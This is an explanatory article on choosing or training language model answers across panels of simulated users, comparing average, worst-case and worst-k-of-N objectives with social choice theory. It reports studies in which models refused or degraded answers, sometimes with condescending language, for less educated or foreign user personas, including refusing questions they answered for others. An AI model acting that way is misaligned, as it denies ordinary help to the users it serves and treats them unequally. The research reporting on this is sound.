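# Worst-case and average-case optimisation of language model answers across simulated users

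## What does it mean to optimise an answer for a population of simulated users?

A language model's answer that suits one user may not suit another. A nurse and a schoolchild who both ask how insulin works, for example, need different amounts of detail. Developers cannot test every draft answer on a large group of people, so some of them use simulated users, which are language models prompted or trained to act or judge as a particular user would. Optimising an answer for a population of simulated users means collecting a score from each of them, then picking the answer, or adjusting the model, to raise some summary of those scores. The usual summary is the average. The main alternative uses only the scores from the users whom the answer serves worst.

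### The table of scores

The procedure starts with a prompt, the message to which the model must respond. The model writes J candidate answers to it. Language models pick each word partly at random, so repeated draws give different texts. A panel of M simulated users then reads the candidates, and each user gives each candidate a score, a number where higher is better. The result is a table with J rows and M columns. An invented example, with four candidates, five users and a scale from 0 to 10, looks like this:

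| Answer | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

A selection rule reduces each row to one number and picks the row with the highest number. An average-case objective uses the row's mean, and a worst-case objective uses its lowest score. The worst-k-of-N objective falls between the two, drawing N users and averaging their k lowest scores.

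All of these rules assume that a 6 from one user means roughly the same as a 6 from another, but some depend on this more than others. Suppose one simulated user scores every answer two points too low. Every answer's average falls by the same amount, so the ranking by average doesn't change. But a rule that uses the lowest score will keep selecting that user's score, whether or not the answers serve them badly.

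### From a persona to a score

Each simulated user is based on a persona, a written description of background, knowledge, goals and manner. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) created 1,586 personas in stages. They sampled individual records from a US Census Bureau survey, so that attributes such as age and income came in combinations found in real people, and had GPT-4 remove self-contradictory profiles (about 8.5%). They then added personality traits according to published frequencies, drew core values and mannerisms from a hand-made list, and had GPT-4 fill in open-ended details such as lifestyle. Other personas also specify how a person types. The instructions in *PersonaFactory* (2026), which rewrites prompts in a persona's style, cover typing style and linguistic quirks and forbid habits typical of language models, such as opening a message with "Certainly!".

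The simplest way to get a score is direct rating. The simulating model receives the persona, the prompt, one answer and a scale, and replies with a number.

In pairwise choice, the simulated user picks which of two answers it prefers. Castricato and colleagues assembled 317,200 such pairs, but assumed the preferences instead of asking for them. GPT-4 first answered each question without knowing the persona, then rewrote the answer to reflect that persona's values, and the dataset records the rewrite as preferred. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the answers, it agreed with the recorded preference 96% of the time. A choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, so a user who slightly prefers one answer looks the same as a user for whom the other answer is useless. This makes it hard to tell how badly the worst-served user fares.

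The score can also come from success after a conversation. Here the simulated user has a goal, talks with the assistant for several turns, and the score records whether it got what it came for. Longer exchanges leave room for drift away from the persona. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) includes a check for this, in which a model reads the user's turns and flags, for example, a 39-year-old who writes "as a 22-year-old". (Whether a simulated user that stays in character also judges as a real person would is a separate problem.)

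### Choosing an answer and training a model

A table of scores can be used to choose among the candidate answers or to train the model. Choosing leaves the model unchanged, but the scoring must be repeated for every prompt. With 16 candidates and a panel of 20, that means 320 scores before the person who asked sees an answer. Training aims to make the model's later answers score better without a panel. It takes more work at the start, and it also changes answers to prompts that no simulated user has read.

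In most existing practice, a reward model replaces the panel. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard form, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the reward model's score, and training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula doesn't include who made each choice. If 70 people out of 100 prefer a, training places a about 0.85 points above b, and the 30 who disagreed affect only the size of that gap. Castricato and colleagues describe this as working for a "representative" user.

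Best-of-J sampling is the simplest way to use such a score. The answering model generates J candidates, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. (The literature usually calls this best-of-N, but here N is the number of users.) The method doesn't require training the answering model. However, it inherits the reward model's flaws, and with a larger J the reward model is more likely to overrate at least one candidate.

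Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method, which means it trains a model by making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For each training prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets one score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the words in the best answer more likely and those in the worst less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. Because GRPO takes one score per answer, developers must first combine a panel's M scores into one, using their average for average-case optimisation or the lowest score for worst-case optimisation.

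A shared answer is useful because the system often lacks information about who is asking. When it has that information, writing a different answer for each user may well be better, but several of the experiments below suggest that giving a model information about the user can make its answer worse.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time for 95 out of 100 users and 50% of the time for the other five, for an average of 88%. An update then raises accuracy to 91% for the large group and lowers it to 40% for the small one. The average rises to 88.45%, so a developer who watches only the average will ship the update. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term quality-of-service harms for disparities of this kind, where a model is less useful to some sociodemographic groups than to others.

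In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) looked for such disparities by putting a short first-person biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. The questions were 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. The researchers scored the responses against an answer key rather than having the personas judge them. The study first appeared in June 2024, and the models it tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all date from the first four months of that year.

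In one comparison the researchers kept hobbies and other details identical within each country and changed only the level of education. The percentages of correct answers on SciQ were:

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.17 | 95.40 | 96.20 | 96.00 | 95.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.60 | 94.10 | 91.70 | 94.80 | 69.30 |
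| Llama 3 8B | 88.70 | 67.44 | 74.27 | 76.98 | 66.03 |

Claude's results stand out because low education lowered its score by 2.4 points for the American user but 25.5 points for the Iranian user. If one user in twenty resembled that Iranian user and the rest gave no biography, Claude's average would still be 94.3%, high enough to hide the drop.

The other rows fit the paper's title less well. GPT-4's score barely changed here, although it fell two to three points on SciQ in another comparison with six less educated users. Llama 3 lost 21 points for the highly educated American, more than for the less educated one, so it seems that any biography disrupts this small model. But on TruthfulQA it scored higher with the less educated Iranian's biography (50.06%) than with none (44.11%).

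Claude also declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when no user biography was given. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% for highly educated ones. Claude refused some questions that it answered correctly for other users.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, asked more broadly whether any fact about the asker changes the answer to a question with only one right answer. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of five factual datasets, removed any subjective ones and put a one-line persona before each question. Some personas matched the question's topic, others were random picks from a large public collection, and further sets varied the persona's authority, reading level and credulity. A system prompt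 told the models to be objective. The six models were Claude 3 Sonnet (March 2024); Llama 3.2, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (all autumn 2024); DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025); and Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025).

Random personas reduced accuracy most in the oldest model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which fell from 87.6% to 59.97% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and from 40.17% to 18.05% on the biomedical questions of PubMedQA. A persona that matched the topic raised its PubMedQA accuracy to 47.59%. Akpinar and colleagues then examined 2,000 cases where a random persona had changed whether the answer was correct. Of these responses, 868 contained a claim not to know something, and 206 were refusals because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. For example, a persona described as a professional swimmer from Colombia did not get an answer when asking who invented the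 hovercraft.

The newer models in the set held up better, but unevenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 lost almost nothing on TriviaQA, but on PubMedQA Claude 3.5 Sonnet still dropped from 53.15% to 44.13% and DeepSeek-R1 from 45.12% to 41.78%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 31.53% to 14.5% with credulous personas and to 16.01% with sceptical ones. Few people would have listed sceptics as vulnerable users, which is an argument for identifying the worst-served users from their scores rather than naming them in advance.

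### Do newer models still do this?

The gap on exam questions looks small in work from 2026, but that work uses different methods as well as different models, so the comparison with earlier results is rough. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 reword medical exam questions for different kinds of users and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 82.4% on the low-literacy wording and 83.4% on the wording for expert prompters, a difference of 1 point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). The expert version also included instructions to reason systematically, which may explain some of the difference.

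User profiles can still make answers worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* that adding a profile cut accuracy on standard benchmarks by up to 4.3%, in tests that included GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also had a judge model rate how well answers left out irrelevant personal details, with 100 meaning that none appeared. With a profile present, GPT-5.4 scored 86.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.5.

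The penalty for weak English is clearer in open-ended writing. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency and collected answers from 34 open-weight models. A one-point rise on one of five fluency dimensions, each with a four-point scale, was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold larger model. Another model judged the answers, and its ratings correlated moderately (0.55) with those of two human annotators. Part of the penalty probably reflects vaguer requests, since one of the dimensions measures how fully the prompt develops its ideas.

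A model's bias can depend strongly on how it learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying the same persona to seven models and found stronger bias from explicit statements than from implicit cues such as past conversations. The biographies in the two older studies are explicit statements, so those studies may well overstate the gaps for users who never describe themselves. Different cues to the same identity can even have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the request was written in African American Vernacular English.

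The direction of the effect can also differ between models. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) signed identical Spanish requests with Chilean names that suggest high or low social status. The effects were small overall, but on employment advice GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to the high-status names and Qwen-2.5-7B to the low-status ones. The newer Qwen-3.6-27B showed no significant difference in tone.

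## How do the average, the worst case and the best sample lead to different answers?

Four simple rules pick four different winners from the invented table of scores above. The highest number in each column is in bold.

| Answer | Scores from users 1 to 5 | Mean | Lowest | Mean of two lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | **7.6** | 2 | 5.5 | 9 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | **6** | 6.0 | 6 |
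| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 5 | 7.4 | 5 | **6.5** | 8 |
| D | 10, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 6.8 | 3 | 5.0 | **10** |

Replacing A with C lowers four users' scores by one point each and raises user 5's score by three. Replacing C with B lowers the same four users' scores by two more points each and raises user 5's by only one.

A reward model trained on these users' choices would probably favour A too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited comparisons and no limits on what the reward model can express, the standard training method ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Across the five users, A wins 11 of its 15 comparisons, C wins 9, D wins 7 and B wins 3. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours compromises that no subgroup strongly objects to.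 A small enough subgroup can still lose, however, as user 5 does here when A wins despite being their least preferred answer.

Other rules fall between the mean and the minimum. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a family of rules in which a parameter, γ, sets the aversion to inequality. Each rule raises every score to the power 1 − γ, adds up the results and divides by 1 − γ. Setting γ to 0 gives the plain sum, γ = 1 corresponds to multiplying the scores together (Nash welfare), and an infinite γ gives the minimum. In the example, A wins until γ reaches about 0.3, C wins from there to about 9.4, and B wins beyond that. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Under that rule, C wins for any multiple between 0.125 and about 1.17. A developer who cares moderately about inequality therefore has good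 reason to choose C, while choosing B would require a much stronger aversion to inequality.

### Sampling more answers is a separate choice

A developer can combine best-of-J sampling, which chooses among candidate answers, with a worst-case objective, which rates each answer by its lowest score across users. The developer samples J candidates and keeps the one whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose the model had written only A and D. A developer selecting by the mean would choose A, and one selecting by the minimum would choose D, whose lowest score is 3. Sampling B and C as well raises the best available minimum from 3 to 6. This doesn't help user 5 if the developer selects by the mean, because A still has the highest mean.

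The metrics max@k and worst@k both concern repeated samples from one model. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) defines max@k as the expected highest reward among k answers to the same prompt. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures worst@k by taking the lowest score among k sampled answers to each prompt and averaging over prompts. Both metrics compare numbers within a column of the table. User 1 gives the four answers 9, 6, 8 and 10, so the best sample for that user scores 10 and the worst scores 6. A minimum over users instead compares numbers within a row.

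Training can improve a model's typical answer while making its best sample worse. Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. On CodeContests programming problems, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance of solving it within 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The researchers attribute the fall to less varied answers.

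The worst sample can also change much more than the average. Chen and colleagues modified GRPO to reinforce stretches of reasoning that appear only in correct solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 47.7% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 45.9% for ordinary GRPO, while worst@32, the score for the worst of 32 samples, was 21.2 against 13.4.

These experiments scored answers with tests or an answer key, so they don't measure differences between users. A model that always wrote answer A would be perfectly consistent, but user 5 would still give it a 2 every time. A larger k also makes worst@k stricter (ordinary GRPO scored 20.6 at k = 8 and 13.4 at k = 32) but makes a worst-k-of-N objective more lenient, because the objective then includes users whom the answer serves better.

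### The case for the average and the case for the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment to defend opposite rules. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people agreeing on the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position, interests or talents. In the table's example, this means choosing an answer before finding out which of the five users one will be.

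If all five are equally likely, the expected score is the mean, and A is the best choice. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that a rational person would maximise expected utility in this way, where utility measures how good an outcome is for someone. Rawls thought that people would instead judge each option by its worst outcome. This leads to the difference principle, under which institutions are judged by how the least advantaged fare.

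Harsanyi's main objection to maximin is that the worst outcome decides the choice, however unlikely it is. In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane could crash, maximin selects the New York job. The size of other people's losses doesn't affect the choice either. If C's scores were 10, 10, 10, 10 and 5.9, the minimum would still select B. Harsanyi describes a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who would live a few months longer, and lets the otherwise healthy patient die.

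Rawls accepted that the principle has such implications, and defended them with Kant's rule that people are ends and never merely means. On this view, passing over one person because another would benefit more treats the first as a means. Harsanyi replies that declining to give someone a resource is not using them. The argument also counts against Rawls, since sacrificing one person's vital need to another's trivial one would treat the first person as a means.

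This reply is strong against giving the worst-off absolute priority but weaker against giving them some priority, because User 5 gains more from a switch from A to C than any other user loses. Another argument for giving them priority concerns the source of other users' advantages. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes Rawls as saying that a fair agreement must remove bargaining advantages left over from social and historical tendencies. Fluent English is plausibly such an advantage. When a model serves fluent writers better and they are the majority, an average gives their advantage more weight.

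Rawls, however, was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not single decisions. His "worst-off" person represents a social class, and Shenoy and Martin also divide society into economic classes in their formal analysis of the principle. User 5, by contrast, might be the best-served user on the next prompt. So Rawls's argument gives more support to helping groups that a model serves badly across many prompts than to maximising the minimum on each prompt.

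Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, helps explain why these two rules dominate the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers. It shows that when scores are fully comparable, only two kinds of rule meet a list of conditions, which include treating everyone alike, not always letting the best-off person get their way, and ignoring people who are indifferent between all the options. One kind adds up the scores, with some freedom in breaking ties. The other, leximin, compares the lowest scores and breaks ties with the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on.

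Averaging the k lowest scores violates the principle that people who are indifferent between two answers shouldn't affect which one wins. Suppose two users give answer A scores of 2 and 9 and answer B scores of 5 and 5, while a third user likes both equally. With k = 2, A wins by 5.5 to 5 if the third user gives both answers a 10, but B wins by 3 to 1.5 if the third user gives both a 1.

### Can the scores of different users be compared?

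According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using the sum or mean of users' scores requires that a one-point gain matters equally for everyone. Using the minimum instead requires that score levels are comparable between users, so that a user who gives a 2 really is worse off than one who gives a 5.

Each rule is therefore sensitive to errors that don't affect the other. Harsh marking, as in the earlier example, distorts only the minimum. If user 5's scores are all three points too low, correcting them changes the minimum's choice from B to C. Replacing every score in the original table with its square root changes the size of the gaps between scores but not their order. The minimum still selects B, but the mean switches from A to C.

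Pairwise choices contain even less information. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian rule ranks the first higher. If each person chooses once between them, the result is an even split, as it would be if everyone were indifferent between the answers. Two comparisons from each person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

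An approximate comparison between users can still be useful. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) shows that even very weak assumptions about comparability can rule out most options. In the example, suppose user 5's scores could all be up to two points too high or too low. Choosing by the minimum score then gives B or C, depending on the correction, but never A or D.

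### What if no answer satisfies a user?

Suppose a sixth user gives every answer a 1. All four minimums are now 1, so the worst-case rule ranks the answers equally, whatever the other five users prefer. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023) discuss this weakness in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, where a treatment rule learned from a medical or social policy trial has to work in a different population. In some possible populations every treatment rule does badly, and a max-min objective concentrates on those populations.

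One remedy is to minimise the largest regret. A user's regret is the gap between the highest score they give to any candidate and the score they give to the chosen one.

| Answer | User 1 | Users 2 to 4 (each) | User 5 | User 6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

C wins, and the sixth user has no influence because their regret is always 0. Harsh marking also doesn't affect regret, because lowering all of a user's scores by the same amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

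The drawback is that regret depends on which other answers the model happened to write. Suppose the model also wrote an answer E that scores 10 with user 5, 1 with user 6 and 0 with everyone else. E would be a terrible choice, but it would raise user 5's regret over C from 1 to 5. B's largest regret would stay at 4, so B would win.

Lei and colleagues also consider maximising the smallest gain over an existing policy. If A is the current answer, every alternative makes somebody worse off, so this rule keeps A. Keeping A is cautious for the majority but leaves user 5 with a 2.

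Averaging the k lowest scores also helps if k is large enough. With the sixth user present, averaging the two lowest scores selects B, because that user's score of 1 is always one of the two. Averaging the three lowest selects C again.

### Can one user dictate the answer?

A persona with a strange demand, or one written to manipulate the result, can do more damage than a user who dislikes everything. Suppose the sixth user gives D a 1 and the other answers a 0. Maximising the minimum score now selects D, and would do so even if the panel had 1,000 other users with the same range of opinions as the original five. By contrast, on a scale from 0 to 10, one user among 1,000 can move an answer's mean by at most 0.01. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a similar problem in allocating resources, where one person with a welfare of 0 forces the egalitarian objective to 0, whatever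 happens to the rest. Partly for this reason, the paper uses the sum instead.

A larger k reduces the problem here too. With the six users, averaging the two lowest scores selects B, and averaging the three lowest selects C. Regret is less reliable because a user can change the result by exaggerating. If the sixth user gives D a 10 and everything else a 0, the largest regret is 10 for A, B and C but 3 for D, so minimising the largest regret selects D.

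Another option is to average scores within groups of similar users and maximise the lowest group average. This is closer to what Rawls had in mind, and it reduces the influence of a single odd persona. But somebody has to choose the groups, and a group's average can hide members who are served badly.

No rule removes the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, applies to rules that pick one winner from people's rankings of three or more options. Under any such rule, except one that always follows the same person's ranking, someone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Simulated users usually have no stake in the outcome, so the bigger worry is that whoever writes the personas could manipulate the result. Using the minimum score at least makes an audit easy, because the developer can look up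 which user's score decided the result.

### When does choosing at random help?

Suppose there are two users and two possible answers. The first answer scores 10 for one user and 0 for the other, and the second does the reverse, so each answer has a minimum score of 0. If the system chooses between them by flipping a coin, each user's expected score is 5, but one user still gets 0 after any single flip.

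Whether the coin flip is an improvement depends on whether welfare is measured before or after the flip. Before it (*ex ante*), the lowest expected score is 5. After it (*ex post*), the lowest actual score is always 0. *When to Ask a Question* uses the ex-post measure. If a third answer scores (4, 4), the coin flip is better ex ante, but the third answer is better ex post. The ex-ante measure seems reasonable for a user who asks many low-stakes questions, because good and bad answers will roughly even out, but much less so for someone who asks one urgent medical question.

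Randomising doesn't always raise the minimum. In the five-user table, user 5 gives no answer more than a 6, so no mixture can have a higher minimum than B. Randomising can still reduce regret. Choosing C three-quarters of the time and D the rest lowers the largest expected regret from 2 to 1.5. Lei and colleagues note that rules that minimise the largest regret often randomise, if the decision-maker allows it.

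A maximal lottery is another way to randomise, using only pairwise preferences. It assigns probabilities to the options so that no rival option beats a random draw in more than half of comparisons. This helps when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. However, its worst case is the strongest rival option rather than the worst-served user. In the five-user table, most users prefer A to each alternative, so the maximal lottery always selects A.

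*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to protect groups of users. Its robust lotteries maximise the win rate against the strongest rival in the least favourable mix of groups. The options are models, not answers to a prompt, and the data come from real people.

One example has three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to each of the others 80% of the time. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, each 80% of the time. Always using model 1 therefore wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. Choosing each model equally often at random wins only 30% of comparisons with model 1 among English speakers. Choosing model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 the rest wins at least 40% of comparisons with any of the three models in both groups.

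The researchers then applied the method to votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They used 37,109 votes on 23 models from April to July 2025, grouped by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery chose among Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.3%), DeepSeek R1 (29.7%), an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick (27.4%) and Claude Opus 4 (6.7%), according to an earlier version of the paper by Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues.

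On votes held back for testing, stronger protection raised the win rate in the worst-off language group and slightly lowered it in the best-off groups. The gap between win rates on training votes and held-back votes also shrank, from about 6% to 2%. The researchers saw the same pattern in HUMAINE, another set of human votes, when they grouped people by ethnicity.

The evidence that language groups disagree about particular models is weaker. In one of the most divided pairs, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other three groups preferred Gemini. That result is based on 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese.

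## How is a worst-k-of-N objective defined?

The worst-k-of-N objective is older than its use with language models. *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) discusses software that uses trial data to learn a treatment policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The data are consistent with many possible ways that patients respond. A policy that does best on average over those possibilities may still produce poor outcomes for a substantial minority of patients.

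A worst-k-of-N objective evaluates a policy on the k environments where its expected total reward is lowest, out of N possible environments drawn at random. With k = 1 and N = 1,000, the result depends on roughly the worst thousandth of environments. With N = 1, no environment is discarded, so the expected result is the ordinary average across environments.

### Why not optimise a single percentile?

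Chen and Bowling place this objective in a larger family they call percentile measures. A percentile measure ranks the environments from worst to best for a given policy and attaches a weight to each percentile. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight at the bottom gives the worst case. Spreading the weight equally over only the lowest 25% gives CVaR at 25%. Putting all the weight on a single percentile, such as the 10th, gives the measure known in finance as value at risk.

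A single percentile is a poor measure of how the worst-off users fare. If the nine lowest scores out of 100 fall from 5 to 0, the tenth-lowest score doesn't change. Optimising a percentile is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Chen and Bowling prove that an efficient algorithm exists when the weight never rises from a lower percentile to a higher one and changes smoothly enough. The mean, CVaR and every k-of-N measure satisfy this condition. Value at risk at the 10th percentile violates it, because that percentile gets all the weight and the percentiles below it get none. Chen and Bowling conjecture that some form of the condition is also necessary.

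The proof treats the objective as a game between a decision-maker and an adversary:

1. Chance draws N environments.
2. The adversary picks k of them.
3. Chance picks one of those k, each with equal probability.
4. The decision-maker follows its policy in that environment without knowing which one it is.

The adversary's best choice is the k environments where the policy's reward is lowest, so the best policy against this adversary is the one with the highest k-of-N value.

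To find it, Chen and Bowling use counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for games such as poker. In each round, the algorithm draws N new environments, evaluates the current policy in all of them and selects one of the k worst at random. It then calculates how much more each action would have earned in that environment, and shifts the policy towards actions that would have done better over the rounds so far. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many environments are possible.

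This guarantee applies to policies that can be written as a table of situations and actions, so it doesn't extend to training a language model with billions of weights. It does cover choosing among J candidate answers to one prompt, because that table has one situation and J actions. The solution may be to choose among the answers at random with set probabilities, as in the coin-flip example above.

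### From environments to users

The N random cases can be anything a developer can sample. In *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) used the method to choose a small set of test cases for game-playing agents, including some for the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They sampled N combinations of an agent and a way of weighting the full set of test cases, and reduced the small set's error on the k combinations where it was least accurate.

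For language model answers, users take the place of environments. Draw N users at random from a population, collect their scores for answer a, and average the k lowest. The worst-k-of-N value is the expected result over all possible draws:

V(a) = E[(S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ) / k]

Here S₁ is the lowest of the N scores, S₂ the second-lowest, and so on. In *Coherent measurement of factor risks* (2006), Cherny and Madan had already defined the same quantity for financial portfolios, with random daily profits and losses instead of users, and called it Beta V@R.

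The five-user table above shows the effect of N. Suppose each user represents an equally large group in a big population, and let k = 1. With N = 1, the objective is the average, so answer A is best with 7.6. With N = 2, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two sampled users resembles user 5. The expected lowest score is 6.48 for A, 6 for B and 6.92 for C, so C is best. C is also best for N = 3 and N = 4. From N = 5 upwards, B is best because the sample is likely to include someone like user 5.

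These values differ slightly from the averages of the two lowest scores given earlier, which counted each of the five users exactly once. Random draws sometimes miss user 5's group and sometimes include it twice. A's 2-of-5 value is therefore 5.73 instead of 5.5. (In practice developers have a fixed panel of M simulated users and must estimate the value from that.)

### How much does each user count?

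Rank everyone in the population by the score they give to one answer, and consider a user at percentile p, so that a fraction p of the population scores the answer lower. If this user is in the draw, their score counts when at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 users score lower. Each of the others does so with probability p, independently, so the number who do is a Binomial(N − 1, p) variable. A score that counts makes up 1/k of the mean, and there are N places in the draw. The user's weight is therefore:

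w(p) = (N/k) × P(Binomial(N − 1, p) ≤ k − 1)

A user with a weight of 1 has the same influence as in an ordinary average. For 2-of-8, the median user's weight is 4 times the chance of at most one head in seven coin flips, which is 4 × 8/128 = 0.25. Cherny and Madan write the same formula as a sum, and Chen and Bowling write it using the beta function.

A user's percentile depends on the answer, so the same user could be at the 5th percentile for a technical answer and the 95th for a simple one.

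When k = N, the probability is 1 for every p, so every user has a weight of 1 and the objective is the average. When k = 1, the weight is N(1 − p)^(N−1). As N grows, this weight concentrates on the lowest percentiles, so the objective approaches the worst case.

The remaining case keeps the ratio k/N fixed while N grows. By the law of large numbers, the share of the other users who score lower than a user at percentile p approaches p. A user below percentile k/N is then almost always among the k lowest scorers, and a user above it almost never is. The weights approach N/k below the cutoff and 0 above it, so the objective approaches CVaR at level k/N. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) writes CVaR at level α as (1/α) times the integral of the quantile function from 0 to α, which is the mean score within the lowest fraction α.

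The table compares three objectives with k/N = 1/4. The last row gives their values when scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In that case the i-th lowest of N scores is i/(N + 1) on average, so the k-of-N value is (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)).

| | 1-of-4 | 2-of-8 | 20-of-80 | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 10th percentile | 2.92 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Weight at 20th percentile | 2.05 | 2.31 | 3.40 | 4 |
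| Weight at 30th percentile | 1.37 | 1.32 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Weight at 50th percentile | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Value for evenly spread scores | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

The ratio k/N roughly determines which part of the population affects the objective, and N determines how sharp the cutoff is. The objective's value is never lower than CVaR at the same ratio. No user's weight can exceed N/k, and CVaR gives the lowest value possible under that limit because it puts the maximum weight on the lowest scores and none on the rest.

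### Is a sharp cutoff better?

Cherny and Madan prefer the gradual version. CVaR at 25% gives the same score to two answers that serve the bottom quarter equally well, even if one is much better for everyone else. A k-of-N objective with a small N gives some weight to those other users, so it scores the better answer higher.

Chen and Bowling compared a gradual and a sharp cutoff on a simplified diabetes task, in which a patient chooses an insulin dose at each of three daily meals to keep blood glucose in a moderate range. Each simulated patient was a random set of rewards and transition probabilities, not a language model, and patients varied in their sensitivity to insulin. They optimised policies for 1-of-1, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50, and evaluated each on more than 10,000 sampled patients. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy for the worst-off fifth of patients and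 worse at the higher percentiles, although both have the same k/N ratio.

At almost every percentile, the 1-of-1 policy, which maximises the average over varied patients, outperformed a policy optimised for a single patient with average characteristics. By analogy, writing for one "typical user" persona is different from maximising the average score over many users, and may even produce a low average score.

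Concentrating weight on fewer users also magnifies errors in their scores. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* bounds the change in CVaR at 1/α times the average size of the change in scores. If simulated scores are off by half a point on average, the mean can be off by up to half a point and CVaR at 25% by up to two points.

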